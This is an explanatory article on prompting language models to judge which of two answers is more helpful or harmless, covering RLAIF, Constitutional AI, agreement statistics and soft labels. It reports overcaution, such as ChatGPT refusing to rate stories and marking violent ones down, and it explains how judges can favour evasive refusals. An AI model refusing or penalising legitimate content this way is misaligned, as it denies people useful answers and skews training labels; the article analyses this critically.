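# Prompting language models to compare answers for helpfulness and harmlessness

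## How a model is asked to compare two answers

A language model is a program that continues a text, one small piece at a time, following patterns in its training data. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to answer requests. A language model can also assess answers. A researcher gives it a request, two candidate answers and an instruction to decide which answer is more helpful, or which is less harmful, and the model returns a verdict. A model used this way is called a judge. Developers now act on many such verdicts but still disagree about what makes them reliable.

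One use of these comparisons is to find out which of two versions of an assistant answers better. Most everyday requests, such as for a travel blog post or advice on a family quarrel, have no answer key. People can compare the answers, but they are slow and must be paid. Using a language model instead is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", a name introduced by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They had six models answer MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, asked GPT-4 and other models to judge the answers in pairs, and compared the verdicts with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, most of them graduate students. Researchers have since applied the method to more sensitive cases. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tests three models as raters of chatbot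 replies to users who show signs of psychosis.

The other use is training. A preference label records that one answer to a request is better than another. From many such labels a developer trains a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. For a request x with a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the usual training loss is

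−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where r is the score. The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, and the loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. When people supply the labels, the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. When a judge supplies them, it is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

Using a model as the judge is attractive partly because its labels are cheaper than human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a judge's label on a pair of summaries cost about $0.06 and a person's about $0.67, at 2023 prices and excluding the cost of training annotators. The judge's labels also worked for training. Human raters preferred a helpful assistant trained on them to its starting model 63% of the time, compared with 64% for an assistant trained on human labels. In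 a separate test of harmlessness, raters called 88% of the answers harmless after training on a judge's labels and 76% after training on human labels. The assistants and the judge in these training experiments were Google's PaLM 2 models, which newer systems have long surpassed.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same request and decides which is better by a stated criterion. In a single-answer rating, it sees one answer and scores it, for example from 1 to 10. Ratings can be turned into comparisons afterwards by counting the answer with the higher score as the better one. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Six models give 15 pairs per question and twenty give 190, while rating would take only six and twenty scores. However, they also note that ratings may miss small differences between answers,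 and they expected ratings to shift more than comparisons when the judge model is replaced. Their comparison prompt allows a tie, while Lee and colleagues used a forced choice, in which the judge must pick one answer.

### Where the two criteria come from

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that a good assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". They chose these words because they were simple and memorable. They described a helpful assistant as one that makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, as concisely as it can, unless doing so would cause harm. It asks for missing details and redirects requests based on a misunderstanding. A harmless assistant is not offensive or discriminatory, politely refuses to aid dangerous acts, and gives sensitive or consequential advice with modesty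 and care. The researchers added that what counts as harm varies between people, cultures and situations.

When a model compares two answers, helpfulness means how well an answer serves what the user asked for and needs, and harmlessness means how far it avoids causing or assisting harm to the user or others. The distinction is partly a matter of convenience. Askell and colleagues pointed out that each criterion reduces to the other if being harmed is never in a person's interest and failing to act in a person's interest always harms them. They kept both criteria because they found it easier in practice to distinguish actively causing harm from withholding a benefit.

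A few months later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, chatted with Anthropic's models and at each turn chose one of two responses to continue the conversation. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other task, known as red teaming, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more *harmful* response. Workers also indicated how strong each preference was. Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so the data contain no ties. Three rounds of collection produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. The "harmless" answer in these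 data is the one the worker did not pick as more harmful, and it may still be a bad answer.

Bai and colleagues mostly let workers interpret "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" for themselves, but told them that "lying isn't helpful". They also gave workers a longer page of instructions for the helpfulness task, asking them to consider whether a response was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help, of the kind a friend or an expert might make. When two responses were equally good or bad, workers were to press a button near the middle. One worked example concerned the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. An exact fare counted as a terrible response, because the assistant could not know it. The best response admitted this, suggested a search engine and offered a rough guess of a few hundred dollars. Workers were also told that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate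 requests. The helpfulness labels therefore also reflected a good deal of honesty and a little harmlessness.

The red-team instructions were shorter and had the opposite aim. Workers were to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". According to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), they also received a brief list of example topics but were otherwise unrestricted. Bai and colleagues later messaged a smaller group of selected workers, suggesting that they also treat confident inaccuracy as a harm, which broadened the criterion during data collection. These details matter for judges because Lee and colleagues, among others, used these comparisons, including their errors and disagreements, as the human standard for their own.

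### The parts of a prompt

In an invented example, a user with back pain asks how many painkillers to take. Answer A gives a dose, with warnings about the daily maximum and about mixing medicines. Answer B declines to give a dose and refers the user to a pharmacist. Under the notes of Askell and colleagues, A is arguably more helpful because it attempts the question. It is less clear which answer is more harmless, because the notes call for care with consequential advice and both answers are careful in different ways.

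Lee and colleagues' prompts for comparing two answers have four parts: a preamble that describes the task and the criterion, optional examples with the correct verdict filled in, the sample to judge, and a closing request for the verdict. Their prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness differ in more than one word.

| Part | Helpfulness prompt | Harmlessness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Casts the model as an expert rater of helpful and honest responses; asks for the most helpful and honest one | Casts the model as an expert rater of harmful responses; asks for the most harmful one |
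| Examples | None | Two, with verdicts: a request about embezzlement and one about ransomware |
| Sample | The conversation so far, response 1, response 2 | The same |
| Ending | Asks for a discussion of each response, then an explanation and a choice | "Preferred Response=" |

The painkiller question would go into the sample as the conversation, with A as response 1 and B as response 2. The judge's only information about the criterion is in the preamble and the examples, and neither of the two preambles defines its key word.

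The harmlessness prompt asks for the *most harmful* response, as Bai and colleagues asked their red-team workers to do, but it ends with the words "Preferred Response=". A verdict of 1 therefore means that response 1 is more harmful, and the researcher has to reverse it before recording a label for harmlessness. The examples in the prompt make this direction clear. In the embezzlement example, one response deflects the question and the other describes common methods, and the verdict filled in is the number of the response that describes the methods.

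Lee and colleagues call short preambles like these "Base". They also tried "Detailed" ones, which resemble the instructions that human annotators usually get. The standard prompt of Zheng and colleagues falls between the two. In it, they ask the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider the helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail of the answers. They also ask for a short explanation before the verdict and warn the model not to be swayed by the order or length of the answers or by the assistants' names. The prompt does not mention harm. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had largely neglected safety, but expected that modifying the prompt would be enough to cover it.

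### Reading the verdict

The simplest method is to have the judge model state its choice, then search the output for it. Zheng and colleagues asked for a final letter in double square brackets, A or B for the better assistant and C for a tie, so that a script could find it. This mostly works. In one of their tests with the standard prompt, GPT-3.5 used the wrong format in 2.5% of cases, an early Claude model in 1.2%, and GPT-4 in none. However, a stated choice doesn't show how strong the preference is.

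Lee and colleagues instead read the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. After "Preferred Response=", the next token should be "1" or "2". The researcher takes the logarithms of those two probabilities, which software usually supplies directly, and normalises them with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logarithm and divides each result by the sum of the two.

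Suppose that for the painkiller pair, under the helpfulness criterion, the log-probabilities are −0.4 for "1" and −1.2 for "2". Then

e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.670 and e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.301

0.670 / (0.670 + 0.301) ≈ 0.69 and 0.301 / (0.670 + 0.301) ≈ 0.31

The two raw probabilities add up to 0.971, and the remaining 0.029 is spread over tokens that are not verdicts, such as a line break. After normalisation, only the difference between the two log probabilities matters. Here the difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is again 0.69.

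The result is a soft label of 0.69 for A and 0.31 for B, whereas a stated choice would give 1 and 0. With a label of 1 and 0, the training loss keeps falling as the reward model scores A further above B. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when A scores 0.8 higher than B, so the reward model learns only a modest preference for A. However, 0.69 is the probability that the model prints "1", and the procedure doesn't guarantee that 69% of people would prefer A. Bai and colleagues checked whether predicted probabilities matched people's choices for preference models trained on such choices. The probabilities were accurate for models trained only on helpfulness data and slightly too cautious for models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. A model that is only prompted to compare answers has not been trained on the raters' choices.

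If the prompt asks for an explanation, reading the probabilities takes two steps. The judge first writes its discussion of the answers. The researcher then adds that discussion to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Response=", and reads the two probabilities at that point. A different discussion might have changed them. Lee and colleagues also ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results to offset position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears.

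The same method works for ratings of a single answer. Lee and colleagues multiplied each score from 1 to 10 by its probability and added up the results, so a 50% probability on 7 and 50% on 8 gives a rating of 7.5.

### Measuring agreement

Agreement with humans is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the answer that human raters picked. Lee and colleagues first round the probabilities to a plain choice, so 0.69 and 0.99 count the same. The percentage depends heavily on how ties are treated. On the first questions of MT-bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the votes without a tie, and that the experts agreed with one another on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Random guessing would score 50% without ties and 33% with them. GPT-4's 85% is also based on 859 votes instead of 1,343, and the excluded votes presumably include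 many on the hardest pairs.

Chance-corrected agreement takes out the part that guessing would produce. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect if the two raters chose independently, each keeping to its own habits. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On a balanced two-way choice p_e is 0.5, so 73% agreement gives (0.73 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.46. If judge and humans both pick the first answer 80% of the time, p_e rises to 0.68 and the same 73% gives a kappa of only 0.16.

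Published figures show similar gaps. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in assistants' answers, eight model judges gave matching verdicts 73.3% of the time, with a mean kappa of 0.47. Ties were allowed, and these figures don't measure whether people would agree with the models. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found agreement with experts between 66% and 96% across 13 studies. One of these studies had 80% agreement but a kappa of 0.59, because one category dominated the ratings.

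*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a much larger gap. Across 21 judges on MT-bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to an even spread of A, B and tie labels, but the formula for kappa implies the opposite. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. A kappa of 0.51 requires chance agreement of about 69%, which arises when one verdict is far more common than the rest. On RewardBench, where each choice is between two options, the same paper found an average gap of 10 points. Raw agreement therefore makes judges look better than kappa does, by an amount that depends on the set of pairs.

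An average can also hide differences between criteria. In the 2026 study of replies to users with psychosis, which used ratings on separate criteria, the majority vote of three judges reached a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappa on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. High agreement on helpfulness is therefore weak evidence of high agreement on harmlessness.

Repeat agreement is how often a judge model gives the same verdict when someone reruns the identical prompt, so measuring it requires no human verdicts. Verdicts can change between runs because models often draw the next token at random according to its probability. With probabilities of 0.69 for "1" and 0.31 for "2", two runs match with probability 0.69² + 0.31², or about 57%. If the software always takes the more probable token, the runs match every time in principle, even though the model's assessment of the painkiller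 answers is the same.

A judge can do well on one measure of agreement and badly on another. A judge that always printed "1" would have perfect repeat agreement. It would agree with humans half the time on a balanced set of pairs, and 90% of the time on a set where people chose the first answer in nine pairs out of ten, but its kappa would be zero on both. Conversely, a judge might favour the humans' choice on every pair, but only with probability 0.69. If its verdicts are drawn at random, they agree with humans 69% of the time and with one another 57% of the time. If its verdict is always the more probable token, it agrees with humans on every pair.

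## The view that a capable model can follow instructions written for people

Instructions for people hired to compare answers are often short and rely on common sense. Bai and colleagues, for example, mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpfulness" meant. On one view, a capable model can give reliable verdicts from the same instructions, because it has learned the ordinary meaning of such words from human writing and its developers have trained it to follow instructions. Reliability then depends mainly on choosing a good enough model.

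*Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) was an early test of this idea. It gave language models the same instructions, samples and questions as human raters. The prompt for one task even kept the warning that the researchers would "reject submissions from workers that are clearly spamming the task".

### Rating stories

Chiang and Lee took 200 prompts, with one human-written story for each, from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from short prompts. They generated another 200 stories from the same prompts with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that they had trained further on the forum's stories. They cut every story to under 150 words. Raters scored each story from 1 to 5 on grammaticality, cohesiveness, likability and relevance to its prompt, answering a one-line question for each quality, such as how enjoyable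 they found the story.

The human raters were three certified English teachers. Chiang and Lee chose teachers because Karpinska and colleagues had found in 2021 that online crowdworkers could not tell GPT-2's stories from human ones, while English teachers clearly preferred the human ones. The four models were T0, an open model trained to follow instructions; text-curie-001, a weaker OpenAI model; text-davinci-003, a stronger one; and ChatGPT in its first weeks of public use. Each model except ChatGPT answered every question three times.

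The cells below give the mean score for human-written stories, followed by the mean for GPT-2's.

| Rater | Grammaticality | Cohesiveness | Likability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 3.76 / 3.56 | 4.29 / 3.19 | 3.78 / 2.59 | 3.35 / 2.38 |
| T0 | 2.55 / 2.44 | 2.98 / 3.02 | 3.18 / 3.00 | 2.93 / 2.82 |
| text-curie-001 | 3.19 / 3.23 | 2.82 / 2.82 | 2.85 / 2.86 | 3.06 / 3.01 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.22 / 4.07 | 4.54 / 4.26 | 3.99 / 3.84 | 4.40 / 4.02 |
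| ChatGPT | 3.83 / 2.98 | 3.55 / 2.48 | 2.44 / 1.59 | 3.29 / 2.02 |

Both text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT rated the human stories higher on all four attributes, as the teachers did, and the differences were statistically significant. T0 and text-curie-001 showed no clear preference. All four models had the same instructions, so the contrast supports the idea that the results depend on capability. Text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT agreed with the teachers more closely on which stories were better than on how much better they were. On likability, text-davinci-003 rated the human stories 0.15 points higher, while the teachers rated them 1.19 points higher. ChatGPT's gaps were closer to the teachers' on most attributes, but its gap on grammaticality was four times theirs.

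ChatGPT also explained its scores. Chiang and Lee showed the teachers its ratings and explanations for four stories, presenting them as another teacher's work, and reported that the teachers mostly agreed. The published replies contain 30 agreements, 2 partial agreements and 16 disagreements. The teachers accepted 11 of 12 ratings for relevance but only 6 of 12 for likability. One teacher objected that ChatGPT had treated punctuation mistakes as grammar errors, which the instructions neither required nor ruled out.

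Chiang and Lee then changed the prompt for text-davinci-003. In one version they told the model that it was a human worker hired to rate the story, and in another they asked it to explain its decision. Mean scores changed by at most 0.23, and the human stories still scored higher on every attribute. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, slightly reduced most scores but didn't change the order.

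These shifts are small on a five-point scale, but 0.23 is more than the original gap between the two sources on grammaticality or likability. The ranking stayed the same partly because the changes often moved both sources' scores in the same direction. A researcher who scored two assistants with different prompts could therefore rank them incorrectly, and Chiang and Lee recommended comparing only scores collected with the same instructions. Neither change altered the question that named the attribute, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of rewording the criterion.

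### Rating altered news titles

The other task used text that was less likely to have been in the models' training data: news titles altered by adversarial attacks. An adversarial attack changes an input slightly so that a classifier, here one that sorts news titles, gets it wrong. Chiang and Lee used three attacks, Textfooler, PWWS and BAE, that swap words for supposed synonyms. The results are often odd, as when one attack changed "buys" to "uses" in a title about a company buying a rival's properties. ChatGPT and three teachers rated the fluency of 100 original and altered titles for each attack, and how well each altered title kept the original meaning.

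The teachers gave the original titles a mean fluency rating of 4.55 and the altered ones 2.17 for Textfooler, 2.16 for PWWS and 3.01 for BAE. ChatGPT's means were 4.32, 2.12, 2.42 and 3.71. It rated the PWWS and BAE titles higher than the teachers did, but like them it rated the originals highest and BAE well above the other two attacks. Its ratings for meaning followed a similar pattern. As a check, Chiang and Lee had it compare pairs of identical titles, and it gave the full 5 for preserved meaning every time.

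ChatGPT rated PWWS above Textfooler, while the teachers' average ratings for the two were equal. Two of the three teachers also rated PWWS higher, and Chiang and Lee concluded that ChatGPT agreed with the majority. The result also shows that with only three raters, the human standard can depend heavily on one person.

### Agreement on individual stories

Averages over 200 stories don't show whether a model and a teacher agree about any particular story. To find out, Chiang and Lee calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two raters order a set of items. For every possible pair of stories, one checks whether both raters put the same story higher. If there are no ties,

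τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

A tau of 1 means identical orderings, and 0 means no relationship. Chiang and Lee averaged the three teachers' scores for each story, did the same with text-davinci-003's three scores, and analyzed the human and GPT-2 stories separately. Tau ranged from 0.12 for grammaticality to 0.43 for relevance, both on GPT-2's stories. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2, so these values correspond to about 56% and 72%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

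The teachers didn't agree closely with one another either: the average tau between two teachers ranged from 0.09 to 0.41. On relevance, the model agreed with the teachers about as well as they agreed with each other. It agreed less well on grammaticality and cohesiveness, and better on likability, where the teachers disagreed most. However, this comparison favors the model, because averaging three teachers cancels some of their individual quirks and gives a steadier target than one teacher. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) gives the same warning about its own finding that judges matched the annotators' majority vote more closely than annotators matched one another.

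Chiang and Lee's study is only indirect evidence about comparing assistants' answers for helpfulness or harmlessness. Its raters scored texts one at a time instead of choosing between two. It tested neither criterion, and the closest attribute it did test, relevance to the prompt, is only a small part of helpfulness. The human-written and GPT-2 stories also differed greatly in quality. One GPT-2 story ends "A man I once was won't be able to marry me". A judge that notices such a flaw may well still be unable to tell which of two competent replies about back pain is better.

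Even the teachers' preference depended partly on the set-up. They had rated all of GPT-2's stories before seeing the human ones. After reviewers questioned this, Chiang and Lee had three new teachers rate the stories in mixed order. The human stories still scored higher on the other attributes, but the mean grammaticality scores were 3.89 and 3.88, so the teachers, on average, no longer clearly shared text-davinci-003's preference for human stories on that attribute.

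### The warnings in the study

Chiang and Lee noticed that ChatGPT tended to give violent or impolite stories low scores for likability, and suggested that its safety training was the likely cause. ChatGPT gave the lowest score to a human-written story about a sniper watching hotel windows, citing the story's violence, prostitution and weak plot. Two of the three teachers agreed with the score, but the third disagreed because the story had made them want to know who the target was. ChatGPT also declined to rate two stories and three news titles, on the grounds that they broke OpenAI's content policy.

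This tendency could matter a great deal for harmlessness, because the judge has to read requests about weapons, abuse and self-harm, and the least harmful answer may discuss the subject plainly. If the judge marks an answer down because its subject is grim, an evasive reply could beat one that explains how to recognise an overdose. Ordinary instructions to pick the less harmful answer would not reveal the error, because the judge would appear to be following them.

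They also warned about false factual beliefs, harmful biases and the effect of prompts they had not tried. The model did the work for under $5, compared with $140 per teacher, and took hours, while recruiting and using teachers took more than a week. They recommended using the model for quick checks while a system is under development, and still having people evaluate the system before release.

### From stories to assistants' answers

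Zheng and colleagues supplied the comparisons that Chiang and Lee's study lacked. On the first questions of MT-bench, as described earlier, GPT-4 agreed with the experts slightly more often than they agreed with one another. The results were similar on the second questions, where, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time and the experts agreed with one another 82% of the time. The researchers also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. GPT-4 agreed with the visitor in 87% of the 1,944 cases without a tie, and in 64% of the 3,066 cases when ties were included.

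When the experts disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgment. The experts called it reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their own choice 34% of the time. Some of the original disagreements were probably human mistakes. But people may also defer to a fluent explanation, so the 34% isn't a reliable measure of how often GPT-4 was right.

Agreement between GPT-4 and people also depended on which models had written the answers, rising from about 70% when two models had similar win rates to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. The models ranged from GPT-4 itself to LLaMA-13B, a small model not trained as an assistant, so many of the comparisons were easy. A developer checking whether this month's version of an assistant improves on last month's faces mostly hard comparisons, because the two versions are likely to be similar.

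Lee and colleagues trained assistants on a judge's labels to test whether the labels were good enough to use. Raters found 88% of answers harmless after training on the judge's labels and 76% after training on human labels, up from 64% before either. They rated each answer for harmlessness on its own because many pairs were equally safe and hard to rank. For helpfulness, raters compared the two trained assistants directly and preferred the one trained on the judge's labels 52% of the time, which was not significantly different from half.

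These assistants improved even though the labels often differed from people's choices. The judge picked the same answer as people on only about 67% to 72% of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, and more detailed instructions had mixed effects on this agreement. The human labels also had errors, so the judge may have been right in some of the mismatches. Closer agreement still seemed to help. Lee and colleagues trained two assistants that differed only in how well the judge's labels matched people's, and raters preferred the one with the better-matched labels, though two assistants are too few to establish a rule.

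Lee and colleagues also found direct evidence that more capable models agree with people more often. On pairs of summaries, the smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people 62.7% of the time, a middle-sized one 73.8% and the largest 78.0%. By 2024 a reasonable observer could conclude that stronger models would agree with people even more often.

### Ranking systems and labelling pairs

A judge can rank two assistants correctly while giving many wrong verdicts. Suppose people prefer assistant A's answer on 70 of 100 requests and B's on 30. A judge that also chooses A 70 times has the win rate exactly right. If its choices are unrelated to people's, however, it will match them on only

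0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of requests on average. It could even match them on just 40 requests, by choosing A on all 30 where people chose B and on only 40 of the 70 where they chose A.

The win rate need not be exact for the ranking to come out right. Suppose the judge makes the same choice as people with probability a on every request, whichever answer they preferred. If people prefer A on a share w of requests, the judge's expected win rate for A is

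aw + (1 − a)(1 − w) = 0.5 + (2a − 1)(w − 0.5).

With w = 0.7 and a = 0.6, the result is 0.54, so A still comes out ahead although four labels in ten are wrong. But these errors increase the sample needed, from about 20 comparisons to distinguish 70% from an even split at the usual 95% level to about 600 to distinguish 54%.

The formula holds only if the errors fall evenly on both assistants. A judge that favours B's style will keep making errors in B's favour, and further comparisons will only make the wrong ranking look more certain. When the labels are used for training, a consistent error becomes part of what the reward model rewards. Scattered errors may partly cancel across thousands of labels, which could explain why Lee and colleagues got good results from labels that matched people's on about 70% of pairs.

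Two judges can also agree on a ranking while disagreeing about individual items. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions with many constraints, three judges ranked 14 models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. Their agreement on single items, corrected for chance, was only 0.53 to 0.64 (kappa). Each judge passed roughly nine items in ten, so they would have agreed on about 85% of items by chance.

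### What newer judges achieve

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured both kinds of success against human votes. They had five recent models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons from 2025, covering nine assistants. The prompt asked which response better served the user's request without defining that phrase, as one might ask a person. Han and Kim showed each judge every pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties, but they had excluded ties from the human votes.

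Human votes showed a statistically clear winner in 23 pairings of assistants. The last column below shows in how many of these pairings the judge also found a clear winner, and in how many of those it chose the same winner as the human voters.

| Judge | Kappa with the votes | Tau with the human ranking | Matching winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
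| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

If the first and second answers won about equally often, these kappas mean the judges agreed with the voter on roughly 54% to 70% of the pairs where they declared a winner. GPT-4's figure in 2023 was 87%. The newer models compared answers that came from much stronger assistants and probably differed less, so their lower figures don't necessarily mean they are worse judges. Flash-Lite and Haiku each named the human winner in 22 of 23 pairings but disagreed with the voter on about three in ten of the individual pairs of answers they decided.

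For other judges, the errors did not average out. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of up to 100 verdicts per pairing to see how many a judge needed to reliably match the direction of the human preference. Flash-Lite and Haiku needed 25 verdicts in 22 of the 23 pairings. Even with 100 verdicts, Sonnet failed to match it reliably in 6 pairings, Opus in 8 and GPT-6 Luna in 16. Voters ranked an older model, Claude Opus 4, seventh of nine, while Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 ranked it fourth. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, and Han and Kim could not tell whether this or the model itself caused its poor result.

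The voters are partly responsible for the low kappas. Each comparison has one vote from one visitor, and if that visitor chose carelessly, every competent judge appears to be wrong. Han and Kim cite an analysis by Arena, *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (2026), in which twelve models judged 1,460 comparisons. Even where all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. The models may share a mistaken preference, or many votes may be noise, and one vote per comparison isn't enough to tell which.

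The two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the small one did, which is a more serious problem for the view. Agreement had risen with capability in the tests by Chiang and Lee and by Lee and colleagues, but their weakest models could hardly do the task. Once a model understands the request and both answers, further capability may lead it to apply standards that differ from people's. Han and Kim suggest that larger models might give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, though they did not test this. If they are right, a developer might prefer the larger judge for identifying correct answers and the smaller one for predicting users' votes.

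Agreement also varies with the question. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compared replies to people in dementia care, deriving each verdict from a judge's ratings of the two replies. These verdicts matched the majority of human raters on 81.3% of 400 pairs, with a kappa of 0.64. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found that a judge agreed with the human majority about the persuasiveness of arguments 72% of the time, although two people agreed with each other only 56% of the time. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), judges agreed with experts on 78% to 84% of comparisons about whether a research plan met its requirements, but on only 50% to 66% about whether the plan could be executed clearly.

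Models did very well on one task close to judging harmlessness and very poorly on another. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had a model judge whether a chatbot's answer showed a specified kind of undesirable behaviour. The model agreed with people on 86.7% of labels, and people agreed with one another on 88.9%, though each of the six annotators labelled only 30 answers. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) had older open models compare replies to hateful posts. When both replies answered the same post, the best kappa with human raters was 0.245 for coherence, 0.159 for aggressiveness and 0.035 for suitableness.

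## The view that the prompt must define helpful and harmless

If a researcher asks only which of two answers is better, the judge has to decide what "better" means. For the painkiller question, it could choose answer A, which gives the dose the user asked for, or answer B, which avoids any risk to a stranger's health. Either choice would follow the instruction. On this view, the prompt must state the criterion, and using a more capable model doesn't remove that need, because the model may just apply its own standard more consistently. Han and Kim's results fit this account. Their prompt left the criterion undefined, and the larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the small one did.

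People have the same difficulty with a loose criterion. When Anthropic first tested its assistants, it asked crowdworkers simply to choose the more harmless answer, and a flat refusal such as "I can't answer that" could do well. For later tests, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, told workers to prefer the more thoughtful of two equally harmless answers. In those tests, an assistant trained only to be helpful was much closer in harmlessness to one trained to be both helpful and harmless than it had been before. The researchers suspected the new instruction was the reason, though they had also changed the company that supplied the workers.

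### Comparisons in Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is a method of training an assistant in which written principles replace human labels for harm. Bai and colleagues call the list of principles a constitution. In the first stage, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers. The second stage uses pairwise comparisons:

1. The assistant writes two answers to a request that is meant to provoke harmful behaviour.
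2. A program draws one of 16 principles at random.
3. The judge receives some worked examples, then the conversation, the principle and the two answers as options (A) and (B). The prompt ends with "The answer is:".
4. The researchers record the normalised probabilities of the two options as a soft label.
5. The labels train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

The judge in the basic version was a pretrained model that had not been trained as an assistant. It labelled 182,831 pairs of answers for harmlessness, one pair for each request. For helpfulness, the researchers used 135,296 comparisons by people.

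For the painkiller pair, the program might draw the principle of choosing the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

The principles define harmlessness only loosely. Twelve of the 16 use "harm" or a related word, and several of these list kinds of harm, such as racism or encouragement of illegal activity. The other four are based on qualities such as friendliness, thoughtfulness or moral awareness. Under one of these four, the judge picks the response that sounds most like something Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi might say. Three of the 16 also include helpfulness as a criterion. A judge could reasonably choose response B under a principle about harm and response A under one about thoughtfulness.

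Drawing principles at random blends these standards. Suppose that, over many similar pairs, the twelve principles about harm lead the judge to give the cautious answer a probability of 0.7, and the other four lead it to give 0.4. The reward model then learns from an average label of

(12 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.4) / 16 = 0.625,

a compromise that no principle on the list states. The blend may still be worthwhile, since Bai and colleagues found that it gave noticeably more robust reward models than a single principle did. But a person who reads the constitution cannot work out exactly what the labels reward.

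The researchers also reworded the principles when they disliked the results. Assistants trained for too long became harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile requests. Some of the principles therefore warn against answers that are preachy, accusatory or condescending. A stated criterion is supposed to give this kind of control. The rewording seemed to improve the assistants' behaviour, but the researchers reported this only as an impression, without measurements.

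### Probabilities after written reasoning

In another version, the judge was a model already trained to be helpful, and it wrote out its reasoning before choosing. The reasoning usually named the preferred option. After a sentence such as "B is less harmful", "B" is the most predictable answer, so its probability is close to 1 even if the judge could almost as easily have argued for A.

The probability that the judge chooses A, over all the reasoning r that it might write, is

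P(A) = Σ P(r) × P(A | r).

Suppose 70% of the possible reasoning leads to a probability of 0.99 for A, and the rest leads to 0.01. Then P(A) is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. A researcher who samples one piece of reasoning gets either 0.99 or 0.01. Averaging over many samples would give about 0.70, but the judge would have to run many times for each label.

Bai and colleagues limited the probabilities instead, moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end of it. A range of 20% to 80% improved the results slightly, and 40% to 60% improved them further, so they adopted the
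latter. Without limits, the trained assistants gave more extreme responses.

Under the training loss, a soft label of p leads the reward model to score the preferred answer ln(p / (1 − p)) higher, a gap of about 4.6 for a label of 0.99, 1.4 for 0.8 and 0.4 for 0.6. Limiting labels to the narrow range helps because it keeps the reward model from learning very large gaps from one piece of reasoning. The limits also discard information, because almost every label becomes 0.4 or 0.6 and an obvious case counts the same as a close one. When the judge answered without reasoning, the researchers could keep the original probabilities, which worked much better than labels of 1 and 0.

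### Tests of the judge's accuracy

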